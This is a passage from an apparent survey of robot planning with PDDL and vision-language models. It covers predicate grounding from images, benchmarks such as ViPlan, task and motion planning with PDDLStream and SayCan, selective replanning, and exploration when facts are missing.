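Rosa and colleagues suggest that future systems could explain the file to the user and revise it after a conversation. If the robot told Sam that the soup would end up in the fridge, Sam could correct a wrong item or a wrong place. To catch the missing door condition, Sam would have to notice that the explanation did not mention the door.

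## Judging predicates from camera images

The tests in the previous section compare a translated file with a description or another file, but a robot also has to compare the file with the room. If the soup problem starts from `(at soup counter)`, the robot has to check whether the soup is on the counter. This is called predicate grounding. ROSPlan users had to write their own code for it, whereas a vision-language model can answer plain English questions about a picture, including questions nobody prepared it for.

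### Three meanings of "grounding"

Planning researchers also use "grounding" to mean filling in a template's variables, as Fast Downward does in its first phase. That step needs no camera because it only lists the facts that could be true. Predicate grounding determines which of them are true.

The word has a third meaning in philosophy and cognitive science. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how the symbols in a formal system can mean something to the system itself and not only to the people who interpret it. Harnad compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more symbols. The names in the kitchen files likewise mean nothing to a planner. Harnad proposed that a system should learn to pick out basic categories, such as horses and stripes, from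 sensory input, and then build other symbols, such as "zebra", from those.

Predicate grounding requires much less than solving Harnad's symbol grounding problem. A switch on the fridge door can indicate whether `(is-open fridge)` is true without any understanding of fridges. A robot can therefore put soup away even if that problem remains unsolved, as long as its true-or-false judgments match how the domain file uses each predicate.

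### How open is open?

Suppose the fridge door is two centimetres ajar. In the kitchen domain, `put` requires the fridge to be open, and the goal requires it not to be open. If the robot counts the door as open, it may try to push the can through the gap. If it counts the door as closed, it may stop work and leave the milk to get warm. The problem is that one predicate is used to judge both whether the gap is wide enough for the gripper and whether the door is sealed. Two predicates, such as `wide-open` and `shut`, would solve this, since both can be false when the door is ajar.

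A cup on a tray on a table causes a different problem. Most people would agree that the cup is on the table, so the model may confirm both `(at cup tray)` and `(at cup table)` if the domain treats the tray and the table as places. When the robot picks the cup up from the tray, the action deletes only `(at cup tray)`, which leaves the cup both in the gripper and on the table in the planner's state. To avoid this, the model has to be asked what the cup is resting on directly, because the English word "on" also covers indirect support.

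Whether a predicate is true in an image depends on the actions that use it. For `put`, a fridge door counts as open if the robot can put things through it. A model given only a photograph and the question "Is the fridge open?" has to guess which standard applies.

### Turning facts into questions

The usual method is to generate questions from the domain file. In *DKPROMPT* (Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues, 2024), a program looks up the preconditions of the next action and uses templates to turn each into a question, such as whether the cup is inside the cabinet. A vision-language model receives the question with the current camera image and answers "yes", "no" or "skip". A yes or no updates the planner's state, and a skip leaves it unchanged. If a precondition is false, the Fast Downward planner makes a new plan from the updated state. After the action, the program checks the effects in the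 same way.

In one example, the robot has opened a cabinet to take out a cup, but the door is only half open. The model classifies the cabinet as not open and the cup as not in view, so the planner's new plan starts by opening the cabinet again.

For the soup problem, the method would make these checks:

| Action | Checks before | Checks after |
|---|---|---|
| `(open-door fridge)` | hand empty | fridge open |
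| `(pick soup counter)` | hand empty, soup on counter, counter open | holding soup, soup not on counter, hand not empty |
| `(put soup fridge)` | holding soup, fridge open | soup in fridge, hand empty, not holding soup |
| `(close-door fridge)` | hand empty | fridge not open |

Of these 15 checks, eight are about the robot's own hand, and a sensor in the gripper could answer them without a camera. One of the other seven, "Is the counter open?", has no sensible answer. It comes up only because of how the domain defines `pick`, and a "no" would make the task unsolvable.

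DKPrompt asks the model only about predicates that a camera can show, such as `open`, `inside` and `ontop`. The researchers gave the robot the true values of some others, such as whether its hand was empty. DKPrompt always treats the remaining predicates, including `filled` and `turnedon`, as true. This keeps the model from guessing, but it also means DKPrompt cannot detect when a cup doesn't fill completely or a switch stays off, both of which can happen in the test simulator.

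The test covered five household tasks, such as taking a pie out of the fridge and heating it, with actions that often failed. DKPrompt's average success rate was 66.5%, compared with 53.0% when it checked only effects and 41.5% when it checked only preconditions. Checking effects probably helped more because it reveals a failure immediately and also covers the last action, which has no precondition check after it. A planner without any perception did worse than every version that asked a vision-language model questions, and a vision-language model that wrote the plan itself did worst. However, that model had to write its whole plan in advance, so the comparison favoured DKPrompt.

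### Judging facts or choosing actions

The benchmark *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by letting both approaches replan as they go. In one, the vision-language model only judges facts, and Fast Downward plans. The model judges every possible fact to produce an initial state, then checks preconditions and effects as in DKPrompt. After any mismatch, it judges every fact again, because a failed action may have had side effects, such as knocking over a bowl. If the robot knocks over a bowl but the action otherwise succeeds, the model does not judge every fact again.

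In the other approach, the model chooses the actions itself. It receives the image, the goal, a description of the available actions and a record of what it has tried, and it chooses again after every step.

The benchmark has 75 tasks in each of two domains. Blocksworld shows realistic images of three to six coloured blocks, all in view. The household tasks, such as sorting books or putting away groceries, run in the iGibson simulator. The simulator applies the result of each action directly, so the tasks test perception and planning but not motor control. Because the robot sees only part of a house at a time, the researchers gave both approaches the true facts about what was out of view. They also labelled identical objects, such as two books, in the image.

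Merler and colleagues screened 21 open-weight models and ran the full benchmark on the best five, with four variants of each approach. They also tested GPT-5.2, a commercial model from December 2025, on the basic variant of each approach. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three levels of difficulty.

| | Blocksworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, judging facts | 46% | 5% |
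| Five open-weight models, choosing actions | 9% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2, judging facts | 69% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2, choosing actions | 13% | 55% |

Blocksworld requires exact tracking of positions, which a planner does well once it has the right facts. Household tasks require less exact tracking, and a model can often predict a sensible next step from the text about kitchens and bookshelves in its training data.

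A test with blank images supports this explanation. The researchers replaced every picture with a blank one and left the text unchanged, but they ran this test on only one model, the open-weight InternVL3.5 38B. When the model chose actions, its success in Blocksworld fell from 16% to 4%, but in the household tasks it stayed at 24%. On the easiest household tasks it rose from 44% to 64%. Much of the apparent visual planning in those tasks may therefore come from the text, which included true information about things out of view. When the model judged facts, blank images reduced its success to zero in both domains.

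### The predicates that models get wrong

In the household tasks, GPT-5.2 was usually right about whether the robot was holding something (86% to 98%, depending on difficulty) and whether one object was on top of another (84% to 94%). It was much worse on three other predicates:

| Predicate | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| `open` | 53–59% |
| `nextto` | 52–73% |
| `reachable` | 42–63% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. Some of these errors are probably disagreements about definitions, because the simulator has a fixed rule for when an object is reachable or next to another, and the prompt does not state it. This explains the errors on `open` less well, because people can easily tell whether a window or drawer is open.

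Even in Blocksworld, models judged `clear` less accurately than `on`. A block is `clear` if it is the topmost in its column, so the model has to check all the other blocks. A program could derive `clear` from the `on` facts instead of asking the model.

Errors about preconditions are especially hard to recover from. In one household task, two windows had to be open, and one already was. The model decided that this window was closed because its panes lined up with the frame, so the planner told the robot to open it, and the action failed. Since the model still judged the window to be closed, the robot could keep trying indefinitely. A model can also miss a precondition that is met. In a Blocksworld task, the model wrongly decided that an orange block had another on top of it, and the planner could find no plan.

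Merler and colleagues tried two remedies. They reminded the model of its earlier answers after something went wrong, and they asked it to reason step by step before answering. Neither helped consistently.

### How small errors add up

In Blocksworld, Gemma-3 27B judged 93% to 96% of facts correctly but solved 7% of the tasks. InternVL3.5 38B judged 97% to 100% correctly and solved 83%. Small differences in accuracy have a large effect because one task requires many judgements, up to 120 in ViPlan.

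If a model is right about each fact with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets all *n* facts right is *pⁿ*. The soup problem needs 21 judgements, six for the initial state and one for each of the 15 checks in the table above.

| Accuracy per judgement | All 21 right | All 120 right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | under 0.001% |
| 95% | 34% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 81% | 30% |
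| 99.9% | 98% | 89% |

A model would need about 99.4% accuracy to have an even chance of making 120 judgements without an error. Asking it for fewer judgements also helps. If a gripper sensor supplied every fact about the robot's hand, the soup problem would need only 11 judgements from the camera images, and a model with 95% accuracy would get every judgement right 57% of the time instead of 34%.

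The formula overstates the problem in some ways, because errors are not really independent. A reflection that makes the fridge look open will mislead the model each time it answers the question. If the 120 judgements were really 12 facts, each judged ten times with the same result, then at 99% accuracy all of them would be right 89% of the time, not 30%. But asking again would not correct the errors that remained. ViPlan ran its models at a setting that makes their answers repeatable, so a model shown the same image and question would repeat its mistake.

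Some errors also do no harm. A Blocksworld problem with six blocks and four columns has 84 possible facts, not counting relations between an object and itself. Of these, 24 state which column is to the left or right of another, and no action depends on them. At 98% accuracy, the formula gives a 9% chance of getting 120 judgements right. GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5 38B both had about that accuracy on the hardest Blocksworld tasks, but solved 36% and 60% of the tasks, respectively. These rates are higher than 9% partly because some tasks needed fewer than 120 judgements.

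Facts can also rule each other out, and a system can use this to correct the model. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), the planner receives a probability for each fact instead of a yes or no. The method treats facts as independent except where domain rules connect them.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the soup is on the counter and 0.6 that it is in the fridge. Multiplying the two gives a 42% chance that it is in both places, which is impossible. Excluding that case and rescaling the others gives 48% for the counter, 31% for the fridge and 21% for neither. Connections that nobody has written down as rules can leave the planner with more possible states to guard against, which makes its plans too cautious.

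### Writing the problem file from photographs

A model can also write the whole problem file at once from images of the scene. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of doing this with asking the model to write the plan directly. In all six methods, the model received the images, an instruction and the domain file. Fast Downward then found a plan for each problem file, and a simulation from the true initial state tested whether the plan reached the goal.

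The researchers used an existing set of 10 simulated Blocksworld problems and built two new benchmarks. For the first, they created 102 problems by stacking real blocks in a laboratory and photographing them with a camera on a robot arm. Each problem came with four photographs, some blurred or with blocks partly hidden, and needed a plan of 12 steps on average. The second has 150 household tasks adapted from ALFRED, with four to six images each. No single image showed everything, but together they covered all the relevant objects.

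GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B both did much better at writing problem files than plans on all three benchmarks. This seems to conflict with ViPlan, where choosing actions worked better in the household tasks. One likely reason is that the images in He and colleagues' household tasks showed every object the plan needed, whereas ViPlan's robot had only its current view. Their models also wrote the whole plan at once and could not correct it after a failed step. He and colleagues also suggest that a lack of extended reasoning held back the models' plans, so the gap might be smaller for models that reason at length.

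Every problem file had valid syntax. The most common error was leaving out a true fact. For instance, a block alone on the table needs both `(ontable x)` and `(clear x)`, but the models often wrote only one. The planner then treats the missing fact as false and can't move the block.

The five methods differed in what the model did before writing the file:

- In the simplest, it wrote the file straight away.
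- In another, it first described the scene in words, which improved success by up to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, but used many more tokens.
- In a third, it first listed the objects and the relations between them.
- The other two had it judge a complete list of possible facts, either all at once or one at a time.

Judging facts one at a time, which is close to what DKPrompt and ViPlan do, worked worst of the five. This may be partly because a model that answers each question separately can't use one answer to check another. GPT-5.2 gained little from any intermediate step. Qwen3-VL had the most trouble identifying the initial facts from the images, whereas GPT-5.2 got these right about as often as it got the goal right.

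### Limiting the answers to possible facts

*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, April 2026) restricts what the model can write. The model first lists the objects in the image and gives each one a type from a fixed list. It can then fill each position in a predicate only with the name of a listed object of the right type. In the kitchen, it could write `(at soup fridge)` but not `(at fridge soup)`, and it could not call the soup "can" in one fact and "soup" in the next. A few worked examples in the prompt show it how to use each predicate.

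The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the model's facts that are true with the share of true facts that the model found. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of real blocks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Photographs of cooking scenes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Simulated Tower of Hanoi | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
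| Simulated kitchens | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Strong models had almost no trouble with the photographs of blocks and food. The simulated kitchens were more difficult because their objects were smaller and harder to tell apart, and because some facts never change, which makes them hard to learn from a few examples. Restricting the format prevents malformed facts, but the model can still pick the wrong object from the list.

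SYMBOLIZER also needs no actions written in PDDL. It searches by trying the robot's skills in a simulator and prefers the resulting states that satisfy more of the goal. It therefore needs a simulator of the room, which few household robots have. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it solved 60% of the kitchen problems, compared with 40% when the same model wrote the plan.

Azirar and colleagues also ran ViPlan's two approaches with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at the easy, medium and hard levels.

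| System, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Blocksworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| SYMBOLIZER | 100 / 100 / 76 | 92 / 88 / 40 |
| ViPlan, judging facts | 80 / 20 / 0 | 44 / 48 / 0 |
| ViPlan, choosing actions | 96 / 92 / 44 | 8 / 0 / 0 |

SYMBOLIZER did best at every level, but its household score doesn't measure how well it judges camera images, because it received the household states as text. The other two rows reverse Merler and colleagues' result. With this model, choosing actions worked better in Blocksworld and judging facts worked better in the household tasks. The model solved only 8% of the easy household tasks by choosing actions, which is suspiciously low because GPT-5.2 solved 76% of them the same way. A problem with the format of the model's answers might explain the low score. Even so, the Blocksworld results alone show that the better approach depends on the model as well as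 on the kind of task.

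## Connecting symbolic actions to robot skills

Even if the robot judges every fact in the soup problem correctly, the plan can fail at `(put soup fridge)`. The robot is holding the soup and the fridge is open, so both preconditions hold. But if jars and bottles fill the shelf, there is nowhere to set the can down, so no arm movement can produce the action's effect. Similarly, the preconditions of `(pick pot stove)` may all hold when the pot's handle faces the wall, but the gripper would have to pass through the wall to reach it.

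### Valid plans with no possible movement

Choosing the symbolic plan before the movements is safe only if every valid plan has movements that carry it out. Bacchus and Yang (1991) named this assumption in *The Downward Refinement Property*. A symbolic description has the property if, whenever the task has a fully detailed solution, a planner can fill in the details of any symbolic plan without going back to choose another. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, they called the property a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice".

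Without the property, calling the symbolic planner again does not help. If the robot stops in front of the full shelf and runs Fast Downward again, the planner receives the same facts and still returns `(put soup fridge)`.

The domain's author could add a precondition such as `(has-room fridge)`, but something then has to work out whether it is true. That depends on the size of the can, where the jars stand and how the gripper enters the fridge. It can also depend on the robot, as can the correct symbolic plan. *Guiding Long-Horizon Task and Motion Planning with Vision Language Models* (Yang, Garrett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three robots need different plans for the same goal, moving a cabbage from a drawer to a pot that is hard to reach. A robot with two long arms moves it directly. A two-armed PR2, a wheeled research robot, has to close the drawer first to get near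 the pot. A PR2 using only one arm also has to put the cabbage aside before it can close the drawer.

### Choosing actions and movements together

Task and motion planning means choosing the symbolic actions together with the grasps, positions and paths that make them physically possible. Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, illustrate it with a pot that has to go on a burner where a kettle is standing. One common way to solve such a problem has four steps:

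1. A symbolic planner proposes a plan skeleton, a sequence of actions with the numerical details left blank. Here the skeleton is to pick up the pot and place it on the burner.
2. Samplers, programs that generate candidate values, propose grasps, resting positions, joint angles for the arm and paths between them.
3. A collision checker tests whether the robot or anything it is holding would hit something.
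4. If no combination of values works, the failure goes back to the symbolic planner, which looks for another skeleton. The new one moves the kettle first.

For the soup, with the fridge already open, the skeleton has four actions: move to the can, pick it up, move to the fridge and put the can down. Its six blanks are a grasp, a resting position in the fridge, two sets of joint angles and two paths.

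The blanks depend on each other. Gripping the can from above may be easiest at the counter, but inside the fridge the next shelf up may leave no space for the hand. The robot then has to grip the can from the side at the counter so that it can put it in the fridge two actions later. If it treated `pick` and `put` as separate skills, it would discover this only at the fridge.

Samplers also need some knowledge of geometry. A position chosen at random in three-dimensional space has zero probability of being exactly on the shelf's surface, so the sampler has to choose points from that surface. Most samplers can't prove that no suitable value exists. Fast Downward can report that a symbolic task is unsolvable, but a sampler that has tried a thousand grasps without success might still find one that works on the next try. The system therefore has to decide how long to keep sampling for one skeleton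 before trying another.

### PDDL with samplers

Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2018), in *PDDLStream*, extended PDDL so that an ordinary planner can use samplers without knowing how they work. Actions take numerical values as parameters alongside objects. In this style, the kitchen's `pick` would become:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?i ?p ?g ?q)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty) (at-pose ?i ?p)
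                     (arm-at ?q) (reaches ?i ?p ?g ?q))
  :effect (and (holding ?i ?g)
               (not (at-pose ?i ?p))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

Here `?p` is the item's exact position and orientation, `?g` is a grasp and `?q` is a set of joint angles. The fact `reaches` means that with those joint angles and that grasp, the gripper is in the right place to hold the item. Nobody lists these facts in the initial state. They come from samplers, which PDDLStream calls streams and declares in a third file:

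```
(:stream find-joint-angles
  :inputs (?i ?p ?g)
  :domain (and (pose ?i ?p) (grasp ?i ?g))
  :outputs (?q)
  :certified (and (conf ?q) (reaches ?i ?p ?g ?q)))
```

The declaration specifies for the planner what input the sampler needs and which facts will be true of its output. The code that computes the joint angles can be any program. The paper's pick-and-place example uses five streams.

| Stream | Input | Output |
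|---|---|---|
| `poses` | An item and a region | A stable position for the item in the region |
| `grasps` | An item | A way to grip it |
| `ik` | An item, a position and a grasp | Joint angles that reach it |
| `motion` | Two sets of joint angles | A path between them that avoids fixed obstacles |
| `cfree` | A path, an item and its position | Nothing, but it certifies that the robot won't hit the item |

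A fact such as `(at soup fridge)` no longer needs to be stored in the state. It becomes a derived predicate, which is true whenever the soup's exact position is inside the fridge.

Calling every sampler on every possible input would waste a lot of time. PDDLStream's more efficient algorithms first give the planner placeholders, such as "some grasp of the soup", and assume that the samplers will succeed. Fast Downward searches for a plan using the placeholders, and then the system calls only the samplers that the plan needs. In the paper's worked example, which has one block to move, the plan needs six of the 13 possible sampler calls. If all six succeed, real values replace the placeholders and the plan is finished.

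Now suppose the milk on the fridge shelf is in the way. The collision check fails, so PDDLStream sets aside the assumption that the path is clear, and Fast Downward has to find a plan that does not rely on it. That plan might use another position on the shelf or move the milk first. PDDLStream can try the original plan again later with new samples, because one failure does not show that the plan is impossible.

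Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling tested four algorithms on 100 random problems from three simulated domains, with a limit of two minutes per problem. On a problem where one block obstructed another, the algorithm that called samplers before planning solved only 83% of cases. The best algorithm overall split its time evenly between searching for plan skeletons and sampling values for them. Its advantage was largest when the robot had to pack several blocks into a small area.

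They also used PDDLStream on a real PR2 for four tasks, including cooking a cabbage and fitting it on a tray beside a cup. The robot observed the scene once, planned, and carried out the whole plan without checking the results. An object can end up in the wrong place even if the robot's path is collision-free. Among the robot programs in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), misplaced objects accounted for 49% of failures, and in 93% of those cases the program finished without reporting an error. Visual checks of an action's effects, like those in DKPrompt, are meant to catch such failures.

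### SayCan and learned estimates of success

PDDLStream needs someone to write the actions and samplers, and it needs the shapes and positions of the objects. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected language to skills without either. Their system, SayCan, gives each skill a short description, such as "pick up the can", and scores it in two ways. A language model estimates how likely the description is to be the right next step for the instruction. A value function, a neural network trained on the outcomes of attempts at the skill, estimates from the camera image how likely the skill is to succeed now. The system multiplies the two:

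score = P(right next step, given the instruction) × P(success, given the current state)

The robot performs the skill with the highest score, adds it to the list of completed steps and scores all the skills again, until the option "done" scores highest. The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, so it doesn't account for failures that make things worse, such as dropping the soup.

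The value functions came from reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, so each value approximates the probability of success. It can therefore reflect physical conditions that nobody wrote down, such as a can being out of reach.

The following numbers, invented for the soup problem, show how the method can go wrong:

| Skill | Right next step | Success now | Score |
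|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the soup | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Open the fridge | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Put the soup in the fridge | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

SayCan would pick up the soup and leave the robot no free gripper for the fridge door. A planner avoids this move by looking ahead through the preconditions, but SayCan scores only the next skill. To open the fridge first, it would have to rely on the language model for the right order. This worked in one demonstration, where the one-armed robot took a bag of chips out of a drawer, put it on the counter, closed the drawer and picked up the bag again, but Ahn and colleagues had added a drawer example to the prompt.

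SayCan also loses information about why a skill is likely to fail. A low success estimate could mean that the hand is full, the door is shut or the shelf has no room, and each calls for a different remedy. SayCan produces no complete plan for a validator to check before the robot starts.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, on a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot had 551 skills and received 101 instructions, such as "Bring me a fruit". Human raters judged whether it chose the right skills and whether it completed the task.

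| | Right skills | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen where the robot had trained | 84% | 74% |
| Real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |

Without the value functions, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The largest drop, from 64% to 18%, was on 11 instructions that tested whether the system took account of the robot's current state.

The gap between the columns comes from skills that were chosen correctly but failed when the robot carried them out, failures that a better language model cannot fix. The gap was even wider for the drawer tasks. The system planned all 21 of them correctly, but the robot completed only 33%, because errors in one movement carried over to the next.

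### Subgoals and constraints for a motion planner

Later systems kept the geometric planner and gave the language model a smaller role. In VLM-TAMP, by Yang and colleagues, a vision-language model breaks an instruction such as "make chicken soup" into subgoals written as PDDL facts. A task and motion planner based on PDDLStream then solves them one at a time, adding any actions needed to clear obstacles. If the planner fails, the model receives a list of the objects the robot would have hit and proposes new subgoals.

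The tests used simulated kitchens with up to 21 objects, and the tasks needed 30 to 50 actions. The four versions had one or two arms and more or fewer obstacles, with 30 trials of each. With GPT-4o mini proposing subgoals, success ranged from 50% to 100%. When the same model wrote the actions and the planner could add only movements of the robot's base, no trial succeeded. Some of the model's mistakes were ones that preconditions are meant to prevent. For example, it generated an instruction to close a cabinet with the hand holding the salt shaker, although the prompt required that hand to be empty.

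These success rates are generous because a trial counted as successful if the planner found collision-free movements for every subgoal the model had proposed, even if the model had left out the salt. The 0% is for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so it is not evidence about what current models can do.

A model can also supply the planner with geometric constraints before planning starts. *Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning* (Yan, Mengdibayev and colleagues, 2025) gives a vision-language model an example scene and asks it which symbolic plans would fail physically. The model writes its answers as rules that the symbolic planner must follow. For a robot that can reach into a shelf only from the front, a rule might forbid picking up a block while another stands in front of it.

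Other planners learn such rules from failures. COAST, an earlier system that Yan and colleagues used for comparison, adds a constraint to the PDDL files each time a movement proves impossible. These constraints require extra predicates, much like the `violated` flag that kept the fridge door shut, and the extra predicates slow the search. The new system, VIZ-COAST, instead passes its rules directly to a solver that accepts arbitrary logical conditions.

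The tests used Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, both 2026 models, on 30 simulated problems in each of three domains. In the shelf domain, the model wrote rules once, after seeing a scene with three blocks, and those rules prevented every physical failure on problems with up to eight blocks. COAST often ran into as many as ten failures before it found a workable plan.

Packing a box and cooking with two arms were harder. The model's first rules were incomplete, and it had to revise them after seeing which movements failed. VIZ-COAST solved every problem in both domains with those revisions, but without them it failed on every cooking problem with more than two ingredients.

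Some of the cooking rules concerned geometry, such as which arm could reach which pot. Others supplied ordinary preconditions that the domain file lacked, such as not taking food out of a covered pot. The results therefore partly measure how well a model repairs an incomplete domain file. The reported planning times leave out the time the model took to write its rules. In a separate comparison of models, writing them took about 6 to 240 seconds per request. The omission matters less when one set of rules is reused for many problems, as it was in the shelf domain.

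Models can also guide the search in other ways. OWL-TAMP, by Yan and colleagues, uses a model to turn a user's preferences into constraints on the symbolic plan and on where objects go. *Kinodynamic Task and Motion Planning using VLM-guided and Interleaved Sampling* (Kwon and Kim, 2025) uses a vision-language model to steer the search, and a motion planner and a physics simulator to check whether each step is possible.

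The motion checks can also send their failures directly to a language model. In *FEIJOA* (2026), a model directs Spot, a four-legged robot, and a program moves the robot only if it finds a suitable place for the robot to stand. In one test, the robot had to put a measuring tape on a cabinet, and a chair blocked one of two identical cabinets. In another, only one of three teddy bears was within reach. When the check failed, the model tried another object, and all the trials ended with the robot in a workable position. On a wider set of tasks, the robot succeeded in 13 of 16 trials that needed one or two skills, and 12 of 18 that needed three to five.

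### Deciding when to replan

A plan can also become incomplete even when every action succeeds. Suppose a robot is told to put all the food in the fridge and all the mugs in the cupboard. When it opens the fridge, it finds a mug on the shelf, and the plan has no step for that mug.

Many systems start a new plan whenever something changes. In *ProAct-VLM* (2026), for example, a monitor triggers replanning when it detects a disturbance. Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation*, argue for being more selective. Their system, ROBUST-TAMP, makes three decisions:

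- **If:** It asks for new actions only when an object has to go somewhere and the plan doesn't cover it, or when an irrelevant object blocks a place the plan needs. Milk that is already in the fridge changes nothing.
- **When:** While the model works out the new actions, the robot continues with actions that do not involve the affected objects or places.
- **Where:** The model labels the new actions as urgent or not. If the mug is standing where the soup should go, moving it comes first. Otherwise it can wait.

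The main tests used Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open-weight vision-language model. The model wrote the sequence of actions itself, and other software checked it, chose the grasps and planned the paths. A simulated Franka Panda arm made ten attempts at each of 14 versions of two tasks: putting away groceries and mugs, and grilling meat. The prompts for the grill tasks included worked examples. Vijayakumar and colleagues ran four other systems with the same model and simulated robot.

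| System | Kitchen (90 trials) | Grill (50 trials) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBUST-TAMP | 94.4% | 88.0% | 92.1% |
| Inner Monologue | 64.4% | 10.0% | 45.0% |
| EPoG | 44.4% | 0.0% | 28.6% |
| VLM-TAMP | 23.3% | 10.0% | 18.6% |
| OWL-TAMP | 17.8% | 8.0% | 14.3% |

The comparison favours ROBUST-TAMP, because 12 of the 14 versions contained hidden objects and methods like VLM-TAMP assume that the whole scene is known from the start. EPoG scored zero because its goal description could not represent cooking. VLM-TAMP also scored far lower than in its own paper, where success depended only on the model's own subgoals. In this comparison, every object had to be in the right place at the end, and the meat had to be cooked before serving.

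Without the worked examples, ROBUST-TAMP's success rate on the grill tasks was only 22%. The examples showed the model similar rules about the order of steps, which the action descriptions did not fully specify. A PDDL domain could state such a rule as a precondition, for instance that meat must be cooked before it goes on the serving plate.

Vijayakumar and colleagues also changed one part of the system at a time, using only versions with hidden objects.

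| Change | Kitchen (40 trials) | Grill (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| Replan for every new object | 95.0% | 76.7% |
| Stop the robot during replanning | 92.5% | 66.7% |
| Rewrite the whole remaining plan | 75.0% | 56.7% |
| Always put new actions first | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| Always put new actions last | 52.5% | 30.0% |

The position of the new actions in the plan made the biggest difference. If an object blocks the place where a mug should go, moving it at the end is too late. Replanning for every new object did not reduce success in the kitchen, but it increased the average number of model calls per trial from 4.2 to 5.5.

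Most of the successes depended on catching mistakes. Of the 140 trials, 44 finished without a recorded failure, 85 succeeded after at least one, and 11 never recovered. The checks on proposed plans caught 179 of the 257 failures before the robot acted on them. The model's first judgement about urgency was right for only 59% of the objects. Trials were also slow, averaging about seven and a half minutes, with nearly six of those spent waiting for or running the model. Letting the robot work during replanning shortened its waits only slightly, from 127 to 118 seconds per replan in the kitchen. The system also ran on a real xArm 7 in five settings, but all the success rates above come from simulation.

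## Planning when objects, facts or actions are missing

Planning is harder when the robot has not yet seen what it needs than when it finds a stray mug in the fridge and only has to add a few steps to its plan. If a cupboard is closed, for example, the model has no image of its contents to judge. The planning files may lack an object's location (where the soup is), a fact (whether the fridge is full) or something the domain's author did not anticipate (the fridge has broken down, so the soup should go in a cool box).

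### How "not known" becomes "false"

If the problem file declares the soup as an object but gives no location for it, the soup is nowhere under the closed-world assumption, and the planner reports that the task has no solution.

When a fact is unknown, the result depends on how the author worded the predicate. Suppose `put` requires `(has-room ?p)`. If the robot hasn't looked inside the fridge, the file omits `(has-room fridge)`, and the planner finds no plan because it treats the fridge as full. If the author had instead made `put` require `(not (full ?p))`, omitting `(full fridge)` would mean that the fridge has room. The planner would return the usual four steps, and the robot might end up holding the can in front of a packed shelf.

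The kitchen domain has no predicate for whether a fridge works. If the fridge is broken and its door still opens and shuts, the four-step plan remains valid and every action has its listed effects, but the soup spends the night in a warm fridge. The planner can't choose a cool box instead, because it considers only the objects and actions in the files.

### Exploring until the planner has enough facts

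One way to find an unseen object is to plan for something smaller that will bring new facts into view. Zhang, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *PDDLEGO*, did this in text games, with a domain file written by hand. The method has four steps:

1. A language model turns the first observation into a problem file.
2. A planner looks for a way to reach the real goal.
3. If there is none, a program replaces the goal with a subgoal from a list that a person has prepared, such as entering an unvisited room, and the planner tries again.
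4. The agent carries out the plan, the model updates the problem file with what the agent observes, and the process returns to step 2.

In the kitchen, the subgoal could be `(is-open cupboard)`. The robot opens the cupboard and sees the soup, and the model adds `(at soup cupboard)` to the file. The planner can now reach the real goal in four more steps. The cupboard stays open because the goal doesn't require the robot to close it.

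The researchers had the model update the file either by rewriting all of it or by listing only the lines to add, replace or delete. For comparison, they also had the model choose actions directly. The table shows the percentage of games that GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, completed.

| Game | Choosing actions | Rewriting the file | Editing the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector | 94 | 58 | 78 |
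| Cooking World, easy | 4 | 94 | 98 |
| Cooking World, hard | 0 | 16 | 46 |

In Coin Collector, the agent only has to move, open doors and pick up a coin. In Cooking World, it also has to find ingredients and prepare them by a recipe, and frying something it should have grilled ends the game, so planning ahead matters more. Editing the file usually worked better than rewriting it, because a model that rewrites the whole file can drop a fact, such as the connection between two rooms.

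When PDDLEGO found the coin, it needed 7.8 steps on average, compared with 13.6 for the model acting directly. But each average covers only the games that method completed, and PDDLEGO may have failed on some of the longer ones.

PDDLEGO doesn't guess where objects are, which avoids errors from wrong guesses. But it also has no basis for searching a kitchen cupboard before a bathroom cabinet when looking for soup. Its errors come instead from problem files that disagree with what the agent has observed. Its successor in *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* also lets the model revise the domain file, which helps if the rules are wrong but creates more opportunities for error.

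### Guessing where the object is

A language model has read a great deal about where people keep soup. Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2023), in *Dynamic Planning with a LLM*, used this knowledge to fill in the missing facts. Their system, LLM-DP, keeps a list of observed facts and a list of places where each unseen object could still be. It works as follows:

1. The model translates the instruction into a PDDL goal.
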